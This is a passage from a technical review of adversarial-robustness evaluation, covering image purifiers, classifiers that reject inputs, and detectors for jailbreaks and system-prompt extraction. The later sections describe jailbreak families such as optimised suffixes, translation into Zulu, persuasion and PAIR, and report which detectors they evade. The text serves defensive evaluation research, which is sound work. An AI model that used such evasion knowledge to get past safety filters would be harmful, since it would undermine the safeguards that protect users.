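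*TARO* also presents a purifier and reports that it is substantially more robust to the low-frequency attack, including on images made to fool DiffPure-EDM. Stronger tests lowered DiffPure's scores, which is a reason to treat this result as provisional until someone outside the project has tried to break the new purifier.

### The same attack can be a different test

AutoAttack is a sensible choice for adversarially trained networks, because their outputs don't vary and their gradients are easy to compute. Lee and Kim ran both attacks on both kinds of defence, with the same classifier design and the same L∞ limit of 8/255.

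| Defence | AutoAttack (%) | Projected gradient descent (%) | Lower of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 63.4 | 66.0 | 63.4 |
| DiffPure | 63.6 | 46.8 | 46.8 |

Under AutoAttack alone, adversarial training and DiffPure are roughly tied. With the stronger attack for each defence, adversarial training leads by 16.6 points. The choice of attack matters less for L2 changes of 0.5. Under the stronger attack for each, the best adversarially trained network of similar size scored 78.8% and DiffPure scored 79.5%, though later attacks may have widened the gap.

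*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the weakness of automatic attacks on diffusion purifiers to unstable gradients, memory limits and randomness. A common workaround, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), sends the image through the purifier but computes the gradient as if the purifier had left it unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that BPDA works fairly well for blurring or JPEG compression, which change an image little. Diffusion purifiers alter even clean images much more, so the approximation misleads the attack. Lee and Kim measured DiffPure's accuracy as 81.5% under BPDA and 46.8% under their own attack.

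Defences that don't use diffusion have the same problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examines defences that run an optimisation on each input. None improved significantly on a fixed classifier, and some made it weaker.

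Effective attacks on such defences can also require a lot of computation. In a small test in *Keep It Real* (2025), a diffusion purifier's accuracy was 69% under an attack that used little computation and about 20% under one that used more. The second attack took two days on two A100 processors to test 64 images. A tester who allows the same amount of computation for every defence will therefore overrate those that take more to attack.

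### Checks that expose a weak test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Carlini and colleagues, includes a checklist of common mistakes. The current version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through it item by item. Several checks need no knowledge of how the defence works:

- **Raise the distortion limit.** Accuracy should fall as the limit rises, and reach zero when there is no limit, because the attacker can then replace the image with one of another class. If it levels off above zero, the search is missing attacks that certainly exist.
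- **Search for longer.** More steps and restarts should make little difference. If accuracy keeps falling, the reported figure is too high.
- **Average over more noise draws.** For a random defence, too few draws give the attack unreliable directions.
- **Compare with attacks that know less.** A white-box attack should do at least as well as random search or an attack that sees only the outputs.

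The adjoint attack on DiffPure fails a version of the last check. In principle it used the gradient of the complete purifier, but an attack on a simplified copy succeeded far more often.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies these checks to two purifiers that clean web-shop pages for an AI agent. Continuing the attack on 20 pages, with an extra restart, lowered one purifier's accuracy by 15.0 points and the other's by 2.5. The interval for the larger drop runs from 2.5 to 30 points, so 20 pages are too few to measure it well. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 128/255, the purifiers still scored 35.0% and 30.0%. A change of that size can turn every page the same grey, so the search missed successful attacks unless the agent could score this well by guessing.

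A test that fails any of these checks is weak, but one that passes them all may be weak too. Carlini and colleagues call their checks "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation and warn against following them blindly.

### Training a classifier to be unsure

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, blame poor transfer on the demand that a network be confident throughout the training ball. Nothing tells it where that confidence should stop. Their method, CCAT, teaches it to become unsure as perturbations grow, in the hope that it will stay unsure outside the ball. For half of the images in each training batch, it does the following:

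1. Search the L∞ ball for the perturbation δ that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class.
2. Compute λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰, which is 1 for no change and 0 at the limit.
3. Train the network to give the correct class a probability of λ + (1 − λ)/K, and each of the others (1 − λ)/K, where K is the number of classes.

The other half are unaltered and keep their usual labels. After training, the system rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold.

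The target for the correct class falls quickly as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, a perturbation at a tenth of the limit gives λ = 0.35 and a target of 41%. At half the limit, the target is almost exactly 10% for every class. The limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.03, so a tenth of it is 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

### Why rejection needs its own metric

A classifier that rejects every input never gives a wrong answer, so it gets a perfect score if the error rate ignores rejections. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 unaltered images correctly, and an attacker can fool it on 800 of them. If the tester raises the threshold for accepting an input, the number of errors can fall simply because the network rejects more images.

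| Unaltered images rejected | Images left | Wrong answers the attacker gets accepted | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 800 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 990 | 290 | 29.3% |
| 300 | 700 | 70 | 10.0% |

The last row has the lowest error but turns away three in ten ordinary users. Stutz and colleagues therefore fix the threshold so that the network keeps 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly, as in the second row. They choose it on separate clean images, without looking at any attack. Robust error is then

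(images with an allowed version that is accepted and wrong) / (images with any allowed version that is accepted)

where the allowed versions include the unaltered image.

This metric still doesn't penalise rejecting an attacked image. Suppose that in the second row the attacker can also get another 500 images rejected. If every rejection counts as an error, the total is 290 + 500 + 10 = 800, and the threshold brings no improvement.

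### CCAT's scores and a stronger attack

Stutz and colleagues trained models with CCAT and with ordinary adversarial training, using L∞ changes of 0.03, and let both kinds of model reject inputs under the 99% rule. For each image, they kept the worst result from up to seven attacks with many restarts. The table gives robust error in per cent, so lower is better. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

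| Attack | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7 | 68.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 |
| L∞, 0.06 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 53.1 |
| L2, 2 | 98.4 | 52.2 | 99.4 | 29.0 |
| L1, 24 | 98.4 | 58.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 |
| Border three pixels wide | 78.7 | 66.1 | 33.6 | 3.7 |

CCAT does much better under the L2 and L1 attacks, which neither network trained on. On CIFAR-10 it even beats a network trained by multi steepest descent, which has errors of 88.5% under L2 and 68.6% under L1. That network trained on L∞ changes of 0.03 and on L2 and L1 changes smaller than those in the test. Its design also differs from that of the CCAT network, so the method may not account for the whole gap.

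The restarts mattered more for CCAT than for adversarial training. On SVHN, the error for adversarial training rose from 52.1% in the best single attack run to 56.0% when the runs were combined, while CCAT's rose from 23.6% to 39.1%. Using only the best single run would have overstated CCAT's lead by more than ten percentage points.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) introduced stronger attacks on classifiers that can reject inputs, using only L∞ changes. At 8/255 on SVHN, CCAT's error was 54.7%, against 53.9% for adversarial training with rejection. At 16/255, the errors were 94.5% and 88.2%. CCAT had led by 17 and 35 points in the original tests at nearly the same limits. The new test allows 5% of correctly classified clean images to be rejected and counts mistakes on clean images as errors. These differences are too small to explain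 the rise in CCAT's error from 53.1% in the original test to 94.5%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, CCAT kept a large lead at the higher limit, with an error of 24.5% against 100%. These results do not show how CCAT's L2 and L1 scores would change.

### Charging for needless rejections

Chen and colleagues also object to metrics that don't penalise rejection. A self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to take over, so an attacker who only causes rejections still does harm. Their metric counts rejecting an image as an error only if the change to the image is no larger than αε. Every rejection is therefore an error when α is 1, while only rejections of unaltered images are errors when α is 0.

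On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CCAT's error is 72.3% when α is 0 and 100% when α is 0.05. Both figures count accepted wrong answers up to the full 8/255, so the difference comes from rejections. When α is 0, 27.7% of images survive, but an attacker can get every one of them rejected with changes of at most 0.4/255, less than half a brightness step. This would be expected, because the training target falls so steeply near the original image.

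Their alternative starts from an adversarially trained network, searches a small neighbourhood of each input, and rejects the input if the predicted label changes. Its error is 43.3% at both values of α, compared with about 50% for adversarial training with an ordinary confidence threshold.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2 without rejecting inputs. Given an attacked image, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search can succeed because the original image is in this region. Every image in the region is within ε of the original, so the detector rejects any that would be misclassified.

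The search is far too slow to use, but the proof provides a check on detection results. If the implied classifier would be far better than any known one, the detection result is probably wrong. Tramèr found that the results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied such a classifier. The check wouldn't have exposed CCAT's original SVHN result at 0.06, which only a stronger attack showed to be too high. That result implies a classifier with about 47% robust accuracy at 0.03, and ordinary adversarial training had already reached about 52%.

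## Held-out attack families in tests of language models and their filters

Tramèr's proof halves the distortion size, so it applies only where a distance is defined between the original input and the attacked one. Text has no agreed distance measure. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and can reverse the meaning, while translating a request into Zulu changes every word and leaves the request the same. A perturbation set should contain changes that preserve meaning, but a limit on the number of changed words would allow the negation and forbid the translation.

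### Families defined by method

Researchers therefore sort text attacks by method. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Common families are optimised suffixes, role play, translation, persuasion and splitting a request into parts. Without an ε, researchers cannot set a persuasion attack and a suffix attack to the same strength before comparing them.

Attack families are also hard to count, because attacks listed separately can share a mechanism. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tests jailbreak detectors on twelve families. Three are versions of one persuasion method with prompts from different language models, two use optimised suffixes, and in two more an attacking model refines the request. Grouping the twelve by mechanism leaves eight. An unweighted mean over the twelve gives persuasion three times the weight of translation.

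### Leave-one-family-out testing

A detector, or filter, gives each prompt a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Its recall is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. To estimate recall on a new family, a tester can hold out each known family in turn:

1. Remove one family from all the data used for training, tuning and setting the threshold.
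2. Train the detector on the remaining families.
3. Test it on the removed family and on fresh harmless prompts.
4. Put the family back, remove the next one and start again with a new detector.

A random split leaves examples of every family in the training data, so it tests only new prompts from known attack families. The result for each held-out family matters as much as the average. Recalls of 98%, 97%, 96% and 25% on four families average 79%, but an attacker would use the fourth family.

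Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, ran this test on AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. They held out each of four attack families in turn, training on about 8,000 examples each time. Recall was 99.90% on one family and 100% on the other three, a mean of 99.98%, with no false alarms.

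The four families probably produce similar inputs for the part of AdvGuard under test, so the test may hold out only one attack mechanism. That part classifies the pattern and strength of links in a graph that connects each query to the most similar earlier one, and it doesn't read the prompts themselves. All four attacks tend to send many related queries, which form large groups in the graph. Even a simple filter that flagged unusually high total similarity, without the trained classifier, caught every attack query in three sets of conversations.

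A better test would hold out an attack that succeeds in a few queries, or one whose queries have little in common. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of attack are possible. The graph stage starts only after 30 related queries, and until then AdvGuard relies on a second classifier that reads single prompts. The 99.98% figure doesn't describe this classifier, which caught 69% of attack queries when used alone on the same conversations.

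False alarms were also more common outside the balanced test. When all four families were mixed into real conversations from the WildChat collection, recall was 98.0% and the false-alarm rate was 3.40%. With nine harmless queries for every attack query, about one in four flagged queries was harmless.

Nayan and colleagues also let two of the attacks adjust to the model's answers and refusals while AdvGuard was running. The attacks copied at most 1% of system prompts exactly, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence. This is a harder test than replaying old prompts, but neither attack was optimised to avoid the detector. The researchers discuss that kind of evasion but do not test it. As with purifiers, attackers who adapt to a published defence often get past it even when held-out static prompts do not.

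### Training on one threat and testing on another

A more direct way to measure transfer is to train a separate model against each threat and test each model on every threat. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) did this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* for retrievers and rerankers, which sort passages by relevance to a search query, and for reward models, which score a language model's answers.

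Attack success is easy to define for these models. An attack succeeds if its edits make an irrelevant passage rank first, or make an answer that people rejected score higher than the one they preferred. For inserted content, the researchers added an unrelated sentence to a good text and counted any rise in its score as a success.

The number of edits, counted in search steps, is a rough measure of a model's robustness, with a higher number meaning a more robust model. The search tried 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, and failed attacks counted as 512.

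| Training | Reranker: steps, token swaps | Reranker: inserted sentences succeed (%) | Reward model: steps, token swaps | Reward model: inserted sentences succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.8 | 21.1 | 93.8 | 2.33 |
| Token swaps | 178 | 21.8 | 258 | 2.04 |
| Changes to embeddings | 76.2 | 20.1 | 123 | 1.99 |
| Inserted content | 52.4 | 0.20 | 142 | 0.03 |
| Combined | 151 | 0.32 | 272 | 0.03 |

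Training on token swaps nearly triples the number of swaps needed to fool either the reranker or the reward model, but barely protects the reranker against inserted sentences. Training on inserted content stops nearly all insertion attacks from succeeding. It also makes the reranker slightly easier to fool with swaps, but the reward model harder. Whether robustness transfers depends on the model as well as the two attacks.

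The combined method looks best overall because it trains on nearly everything in the test. The only attack left out of all training used word swaps proposed by a language model that fills in blanks. On this attack, combined training raised the number of steps by a factor of 1.3 for the reranker and 1.7 for the reward model, compared with 2.4 and 2.9 for the token swaps included in its training. The held-out attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time against both models.

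The step budget limits the attacker's edits but not how much they change a passage's meaning. Hundreds of edits could make an irrelevant passage relevant, and ranking it first would then be correct. Tamber and colleagues chose a large budget because a small one makes models look more robust than they are.

The reward models were also tested in reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training can expose weaknesses in the reward model that nobody listed in advance. According to a language-model judge, language models trained with the combined reward models won about 46% of comparisons against models trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 39% to 43%. The advantage is small but statistically significant.

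### Recognising that an attack is new

A system could also raise an alarm when incoming attacks don't resemble any it knows. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, tested this idea on eleven sources, each defined as an attack method applied to a particular target model. They held out each source in turn.

Their method uses conformal p-values, which compare a new prompt with stored examples from each known source k:

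p_k = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far from the source's centre) / (n_k + 1)

Here n_k is the number of stored prompts, and the distance comes from the target model's activations. A small p_k means that the prompt would be unusual for that source. For each source, the system averages −log p_k over the last ten prompts, and it then takes the smallest of these averages. It raises an alarm if this value stays above a threshold for three steps in a row.

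In the main test the threshold was 2.556, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.08. Suppose a new attack has p-values of 0.01 for nine known sources and 0.2 for a tenth. The smallest average is −log 0.2, or about 1.6, which is below the threshold, so the prompts fit the tenth source well enough to avoid an alarm.

Across 330 combinations of held-out source, target model and random seed, the system detected 45.8% of switches to an unseen source (95% interval 33.5% to 62.7%). A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8% (49.0% to 79.3%). The intervals are wide because Qian and colleagues computed them by resampling only eleven held-out sources. Neither version raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source, and both rarely did when the attacker switched between known sources.

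Detection depended almost entirely on a source's distance from the nearest known source, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven. Attacks close to a known one were harder to notice as new, whereas ImageNet-C corruptions were easier to handle when they were close to the training augmentations. Missing a new source may do little harm if it resembles a known attack closely enough for an ordinary detector to catch it.

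The alarm can't replace such a detector, since it compares prompts only with known attacks and assumes the stream consists of attacks. Qian and colleagues therefore added it to existing filters and replayed recorded attacks that had originally succeeded. One filter, MTK, blocked 39.7% of these attacks on its own, and 47.1% or 49.7% with the alarm, depending on the version. These figures for the alarm are based on the assumption that stricter review of every prompt after an alarm would prevent the harmful answers.

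### One request, 500 prompts

The number of prompts in a family can overstate how much a test covers. Tehabsim and colleagues tested 500 prompts from one suffix family, SAA, but found that the released prompts all contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in the suffix. If a detector missed these prompts, the cause could be the suffixes or something peculiar to that request.

To separate these explanations, they rebuilt the family with 850 distinct requests, keeping the original template and suffixes, and also tested the same requests without suffixes. The table gives MTK's recall in per cent at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, for detectors built on four language models.

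| Language model | Original SAA | 850 requests | 850 requests, no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 93.5 |
| Llama-3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 96.9 |
| Mistral | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Vicuna | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.7 |

The original recall figures hold up, and on the two Llama models the suffix is clearly responsible for the misses. But the narrow sample did distort MTK's AUROC (the chance that it scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt), which fell from 0.850 to 0.745 on Vicuna. The researchers reused the published suffixes without optimising them for the new requests, so suffixes optimised for those requests might give different results.

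Duplicate requests can also appear across attack families, since many jailbreak studies draw on the same lists of harmful requests, such as AdvBench. If a request appears in training with role play and in the test with a persuasive wrapper, a detector might recognise the request without having learned anything about persuasion. A strict test would hold out both the family and the requests.

### High AUROC, low recall

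AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all users. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 10,000 at 1%.

Suppose every attack in a family scores higher than 93% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 7%. The AUROC is 0.93, which looks good. But recall is zero at a false-alarm rate of 5%, because the threshold lies above all the attacks, and 100% at a rate of 8%, because the threshold lies below them.

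MTK came close to this on Llama-2. Its recall on SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the measured false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Some of its other results on the same model show how poorly AUROC predicts recall:

| Family | AUROC | Recall at about 5% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved templates | 0.969 | 93.6 |
| Optimised suffixes (SAA) | 0.942 | 11.4 |
| Refinement by a second model (PAIR) | 0.936 | 76.8 |
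| Translation into Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4 |
| JailJudge prompts | 0.895 | 54.8 |

How much recall an AUROC guarantees is easy to work out. At a false-alarm rate of α, a share α of harmless prompts score above the threshold, and so above every missed attack. This gives

1 − AUROC ≥ α · (1 − recall), or recall ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/α

At a false-positive rate (α) of 5%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 must have a recall of at least 60%, but one with an AUROC of 0.95 could miss every attack. At 1%, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 could miss every attack. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors of this kind, which read a model's internal signals. The detectors' mean AUROC reached 0.962, but none had a mean recall above 41.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

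The false-alarm rate depends on which harmless prompts the tester uses. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false alarms on curated instructions, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users. Resetting the threshold on real prompts cut mean recall on Llama-2 from 96.5% to 57.0%. Recall figures from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even if both are reported at a 5% false-alarm rate.

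### Detectors built without any attacks

Some detectors are trained without attack data. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector for models that take both images and text, using only ordinary safe requests and plain harmful ones. At each layer of the model, a linear classifier estimates the probability that the request is unsafe. A second network learns to compress and rebuild the list of these probabilities for safe requests. The system flags a new request if the network rebuilds its list badly.

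The table gives the mean and lowest AUROC over five attacks on three models.

| Detector | LLaVA: mean, worst | Qwen2.5-VL: mean, worst | CogVLM: mean, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Detect | 0.9999, 0.9997 | 0.9999, 0.9999 | 0.9999, 0.9998 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.867, 0.453 | 0.676, 0.337 | 0.941, 0.886 |
| GradSafe | 0.730, 0.056 | 0.953, 0.903 | 0.755, 0.452 |
| JailGuard | 0.729, 0.616 | 0.526, 0.266 | 0.737, 0.528 |

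On LLaVA, GradSafe and JailGuard have almost the same mean, but their worst results differ widely. GradSafe's worst result, 0.056, means that under one attack it scored nearly all attacked inputs as safer than harmless ones.

Learning to Detect's scores are high enough for the formula to be useful. An AUROC of 0.9997 guarantees a recall of at least 99.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and at least 97% at 1%. The guarantee holds only for harmless inputs like those in the test. The system flags whatever looks unlike its safe training data, which came from one set of visual questions with generated pictures. Unusual but harmless requests could therefore cause many more false alarms.

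The comparison also leaves out Llama Guard 2, which Liang and colleagues give as an example of a detector trained on attacks, so it doesn't show how much such training helps. AdvGuard, which trains on attacks, had a mean recall of 99.98% and a recall of 99.90% on its worst fold, but on a different task.

Tehabsim and colleagues come closer to an answer with MTK, which normally compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful examples and needs no jailbreak examples. They replaced 200 of the harmful examples with prompts built like SAA attacks, then reset the threshold. All figures are percentage recall at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

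| Language model | SAA, before → after | Mean of the other eleven, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0 → 70.6 | 61.0 → 56.4 |
| Llama-3 | 0.2 → 100.0 | 78.5 → 72.7 |
| Mistral | 43.8 → 32.4 | 47.2 → 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 1.1 → 100.0 | 56.3 → 49.2 |

On Llama-3, the uninformed version has a regret of 99.8 points on SAA compared with the informed one. Using the same number of ordinary harmful requests in place of the SAA examples left SAA recall at 0.2%, so the gain came from knowing the attack family. However, adding the SAA examples lowered recall on the other families by 5.8 points, and mean recall over all twelve rose only from 72.0% to 75.0%. On Mistral, adding them lowered both measures.

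### How the judge changes the success rate

A detector's recall is the share of attack prompts it flags, even if some of those prompts would have failed anyway. Measuring harm requires judging the model's answers, which researchers increasingly leave to automated graders, such as the two that disagreed about R2D2 under PAIR.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. On 400 answers, some of them refusals, the judges' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 81.2% for JailbreakBench to 92.5% for JADES. JailbreakBench's judge gives one overall verdict, while JADES splits the request into weighted questions and scores the answer to each.

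A second set contained 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Human labels | JADES | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes identified, out of 73 | 73 | 67 | 55 |
| Failures counted as successes, out of 257 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Measured success rate (%) | 22.1 | 23.3 | 25.8 |

The success rates are close because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. They would cancel much less for a strong defence, which leaves few real successes to miss. If the true success rate were 2% and the answers were as hard to judge as these, the measured rate would be about 6% with JADES and about 13% with JailbreakBench. Outright refusals are presumably easier to judge, so the overestimate may be smaller in practice.

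JADES was the most accurate judge on both sets, although the first set comes from the paper that introduced JADES. Mu gave five of the judges the same underlying language model, which makes their methods easier to compare but means that some of them differ from their released versions.

A judge's agreement with human labels also depends on what people were asked to label. The HarmBench judge matched the human labels on 88.3% of answers in the first set. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that the judge had marked as harmful, and only three met their stricter standard, which required an answer to give help that someone could act on.

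## How to compare the two kinds of defence fairly

The ranking of two defences depends on which attacks count towards the score and which of those attacks each developer knew about, just as a jailbreak success rate depends on who judges the answers.

### The same accuracies can give two winners

P and K are two invented defences. P was trained only against L∞ changes, and K was trained against both L∞ changes and the warping attack Elastic. For each of four attacks, the table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of P, K and a specialist for that attack. Regret is the specialist's accuracy minus the defence's, in percentage points.

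| Attack | Specialist | P | K | Regret of P | Regret of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 60 | 58 | 58 | 2 | 2 |
| L2 | 65 | 52 | 54 | 13 | 11 |
| Elastic | 50 | 30 | 48 | 20 | 2 |
| Snow | 40 | 28 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Mean | 53.75 | 42 | 43 | 11.75 | 10.75 |

K has the higher mean accuracy only because of Elastic. Over the other three attacks, P leads by 4.7 points on average. On L2 and Snow, which neither defence trained on, P scores 40 and K scores 33.

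Other ways of summing up the table also disagree:

- Mean regret always ranks defences in the same order as mean accuracy, because it is the specialists' mean minus the defence's mean.
- Maximum regret is 20 for P and 28 for K, so P wins.
- Worst-case accuracy, the lowest figure in the column, is 28 for P and 12 for K. P's lowest accuracy is on Snow, but its largest regret is on Elastic, because Snow is hard even for a specialist.
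- Union accuracy depends on whether the attacks fool the network on the same images, which the table doesn't show. It is at most 28% for P and 12% for K, and could be zero for either. To compute it, a tester has to record the result for every image under every attack.

The choice between P and K depends on how common warping is. Suppose a share q of the attacks in deployment is Elastic and the rest split evenly between L2 and Snow. The expected accuracies are

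P: 30q + 40(1 − q)

K: 48q + 33(1 − q)

The two defences do equally well when 18q = 7(1 − q), which gives q = 0.28. P is better if warping is rarer than that, and K if it is more common. This calculation suits perturbations that arise by chance. An attacker who can choose the perturbation would use Snow against either defence, leaving P with 28% accuracy and K with 12%.

The same reversal can happen in real networks. Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 against L2 changes, with a penalty on how far an attack moves the class scores. They then fine-tuned it for ten epochs on the warping attack StAdv, keeping the penalty. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

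| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on warping |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.8 | 62.2 |
| Warping | 48.2 | 61.5 |
| L∞ | 34.0 | 21.4 |
| Recolouring | 65.5 | 70.9 |
| Mean | 54.4 | 54.0 |
| Union | 31.3 | 21.1 |

The fine-tuned version averages 61.9 over L2 and warping, compared with 59.0 for the original. The original is better over L∞ and recolouring, which neither version trained on, with an average of 49.7 to 46.1. The two versions would tie if about 21% of attacks were warps and the rest were split equally between L∞ and recolouring. Both versions have the same architecture and training images, so the extra training on warping caused the reversal.

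### What to declare, match and supply

A fair comparison starts with a list of what each defence's developer had to work with. The list should include the attacks and strengths used in training, any examples of perturbed inputs, and the pretraining data as far as it is known. It should also include the attacks used during development, the settings they helped to choose, and how often the developer ran them. Listing attacks by name is not enough, because a test attack with a new name may still fall within a broad training set or resemble an augmentation. Testers should report that similarity next to the score where they can measure it.

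Several other things should be equal, or as nearly equal as the tester can make them:

- **Architecture, pretraining and training data.** On ImageNet-UA, changing the backbone raised the score more than adversarial training did.
- **Training computation.** K has to search for two attacks at each step and P for only one. If K trains for half as many epochs to compensate, any weakness may come from the shorter training.
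- **Clean accuracy.** The tester can train each defence at several strengths and compare them at the same clean accuracy. If one version of a defence has 80% clean and 40% robust accuracy, and another has 76% and 46%, the defence would score about 43% at a clean accuracy of 78%.
- **Tuning effort.** Each developer should get the same number of trials or the same computing time, and the same access to development attacks.
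- **Attack effort.** Each defence should face the strongest attack that anyone can find for it, including an adaptive one. Running an identical attack on both can favour the defence that is harder to attack.

A fair comparison needs equally thorough attacks on both defences, as well as the same attack limit. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) studies defences that alter a model's outputs to stop others from training copies on them. Its experiments show that conclusions about a defence can change with how fully the attacker exploits a single fixed threat model.

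The test also needs to include several strengths of each perturbation. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that a model's advantage at one strength of a shift may not hold when the shift is only slightly stronger. P's 12-point regret on Snow could therefore shrink or double at the next strength, and so could K's.

Four kinds of reference model make the scores easier to interpret, and the simplest is the undefended model. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how many of the refusals credited to a guardrail, a filter placed around a language model, are actually due to the guardrail. The paper contrasts this question with earlier work on whether attacks were strong enough. If a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests unaided and 85 with a guardrail, the guardrail should be credited with only 5 of the 85 refusals.

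Comparing a new method with a well-tuned Lp-trained baseline shows whether it improves on ordinary adversarial training. Specialist models, each trained against one attack, show how much accuracy is attainable under that attack.

The last reference is a network trained on all the test attacks at once, which splits regret into two parts:

specialist − defence = (specialist − joint network) + (joint network − defence)

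Suppose a joint network scores 44% on Elastic. Then 6 of P's 20 points of regret come from making one network cover four attacks, and the other 14 come from not training on Elastic. Without the joint network, a reader might attribute all 20 to not training on Elastic. The 14-point part can be negative in other cases if the joint network is badly trained.

For the invented comparison, this means training seven reference networks, or six if the L∞ specialist doubles as the Lp baseline. This workload matters because researchers already hold defences to a higher standard than attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model, while a defence is expected to hold across many models, datasets and adapted attacks. It also cites surveys that found recurring faults in tests of defences, including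 non-adaptive attacks and cherry-picked threat models. A short protocol that developers follow would be more useful than a complete one they ignore. Developers who need to reduce the work should cut the number of strengths or attacks before the specialists, since without the specialists nobody can tell a weak defence from a hard attack.

### MultiRobustBench

MultiRobustBench (2023) is the largest attempt to rank, on one scale, defences with different knowledge of the attacks. Dai and colleagues tested sixteen CIFAR-10 networks under nine types of attack, each at twenty strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. The types were L1, L2 and L∞ changes, warping (StAdv), recolouring, Elastic, two versions of JPEG, and perceptual attacks. The highest L∞ limit is 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, and the highest L2 limit is 2.5, five times the usual 0.5.

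Their main score, the competitiveness ratio, divides a network's accuracy under each attack by a specialist's:

CR(average) = 100 × mean over A of [ Acc(A) / Acc*(A) ]

CR(worst) = 100 × min over A of [ Acc(A) / Acc*(A) ]

Here Acc*(A) is the mean accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks trained on attack A. The competitiveness ratio counts every attack strength equally, unlike the 2019 UAR score, which adds up the accuracies before dividing.

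This choice can change which defence scores higher when the results are close. In the invented example, K beats P by 80.0 to 78.1 if we add the accuracies before dividing, but P beats K by 76.7 to 76.4 if we divide first and then average.

The three highest average ratios were as follows. All three networks have the same architecture, a WideResNet.

| Defence | Attacks used in training | Additional training images | Clean (%) | Average ratio |
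|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Noise Generator | L1, L2, L∞ | Yes | 88.9 | 67.8 |
| L2 adversarial training | L2 | Yes, a million synthetic ones | 91.8 | 65.4 |
| Meta Noise Generator | L1, L2, L∞ | No | 81.5 | 63.5 |

Extra training images raise the Meta Noise Generator's ratio by 4.2 points, but its lead over the second entry is only 2.3 points. Without those images, it falls behind a defence trained against only one type of attack. The table therefore can't show which method would perform best with identical data.

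The worst-case results are far lower. The best ratio is 3.30, from perceptual training with variation regularisation. Perceptual training alone scores 3.04, and the defence trained on no attacks scores 2.47. These three networks rank fourth to sixth on the average ratio and have the lowest clean accuracies on the leaderboard.

Since a specialist can't exceed 100% accuracy, a worst-case ratio of 3.30 means that at least one attack reduces the best network to 3.3% accuracy or less. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, and a program that labelled every image "cat" would rank first with a worst-case ratio of at least 10. The leaderboard shows that every defence fails badly against at least one attack, but ranking them by worst-case ratio means little.

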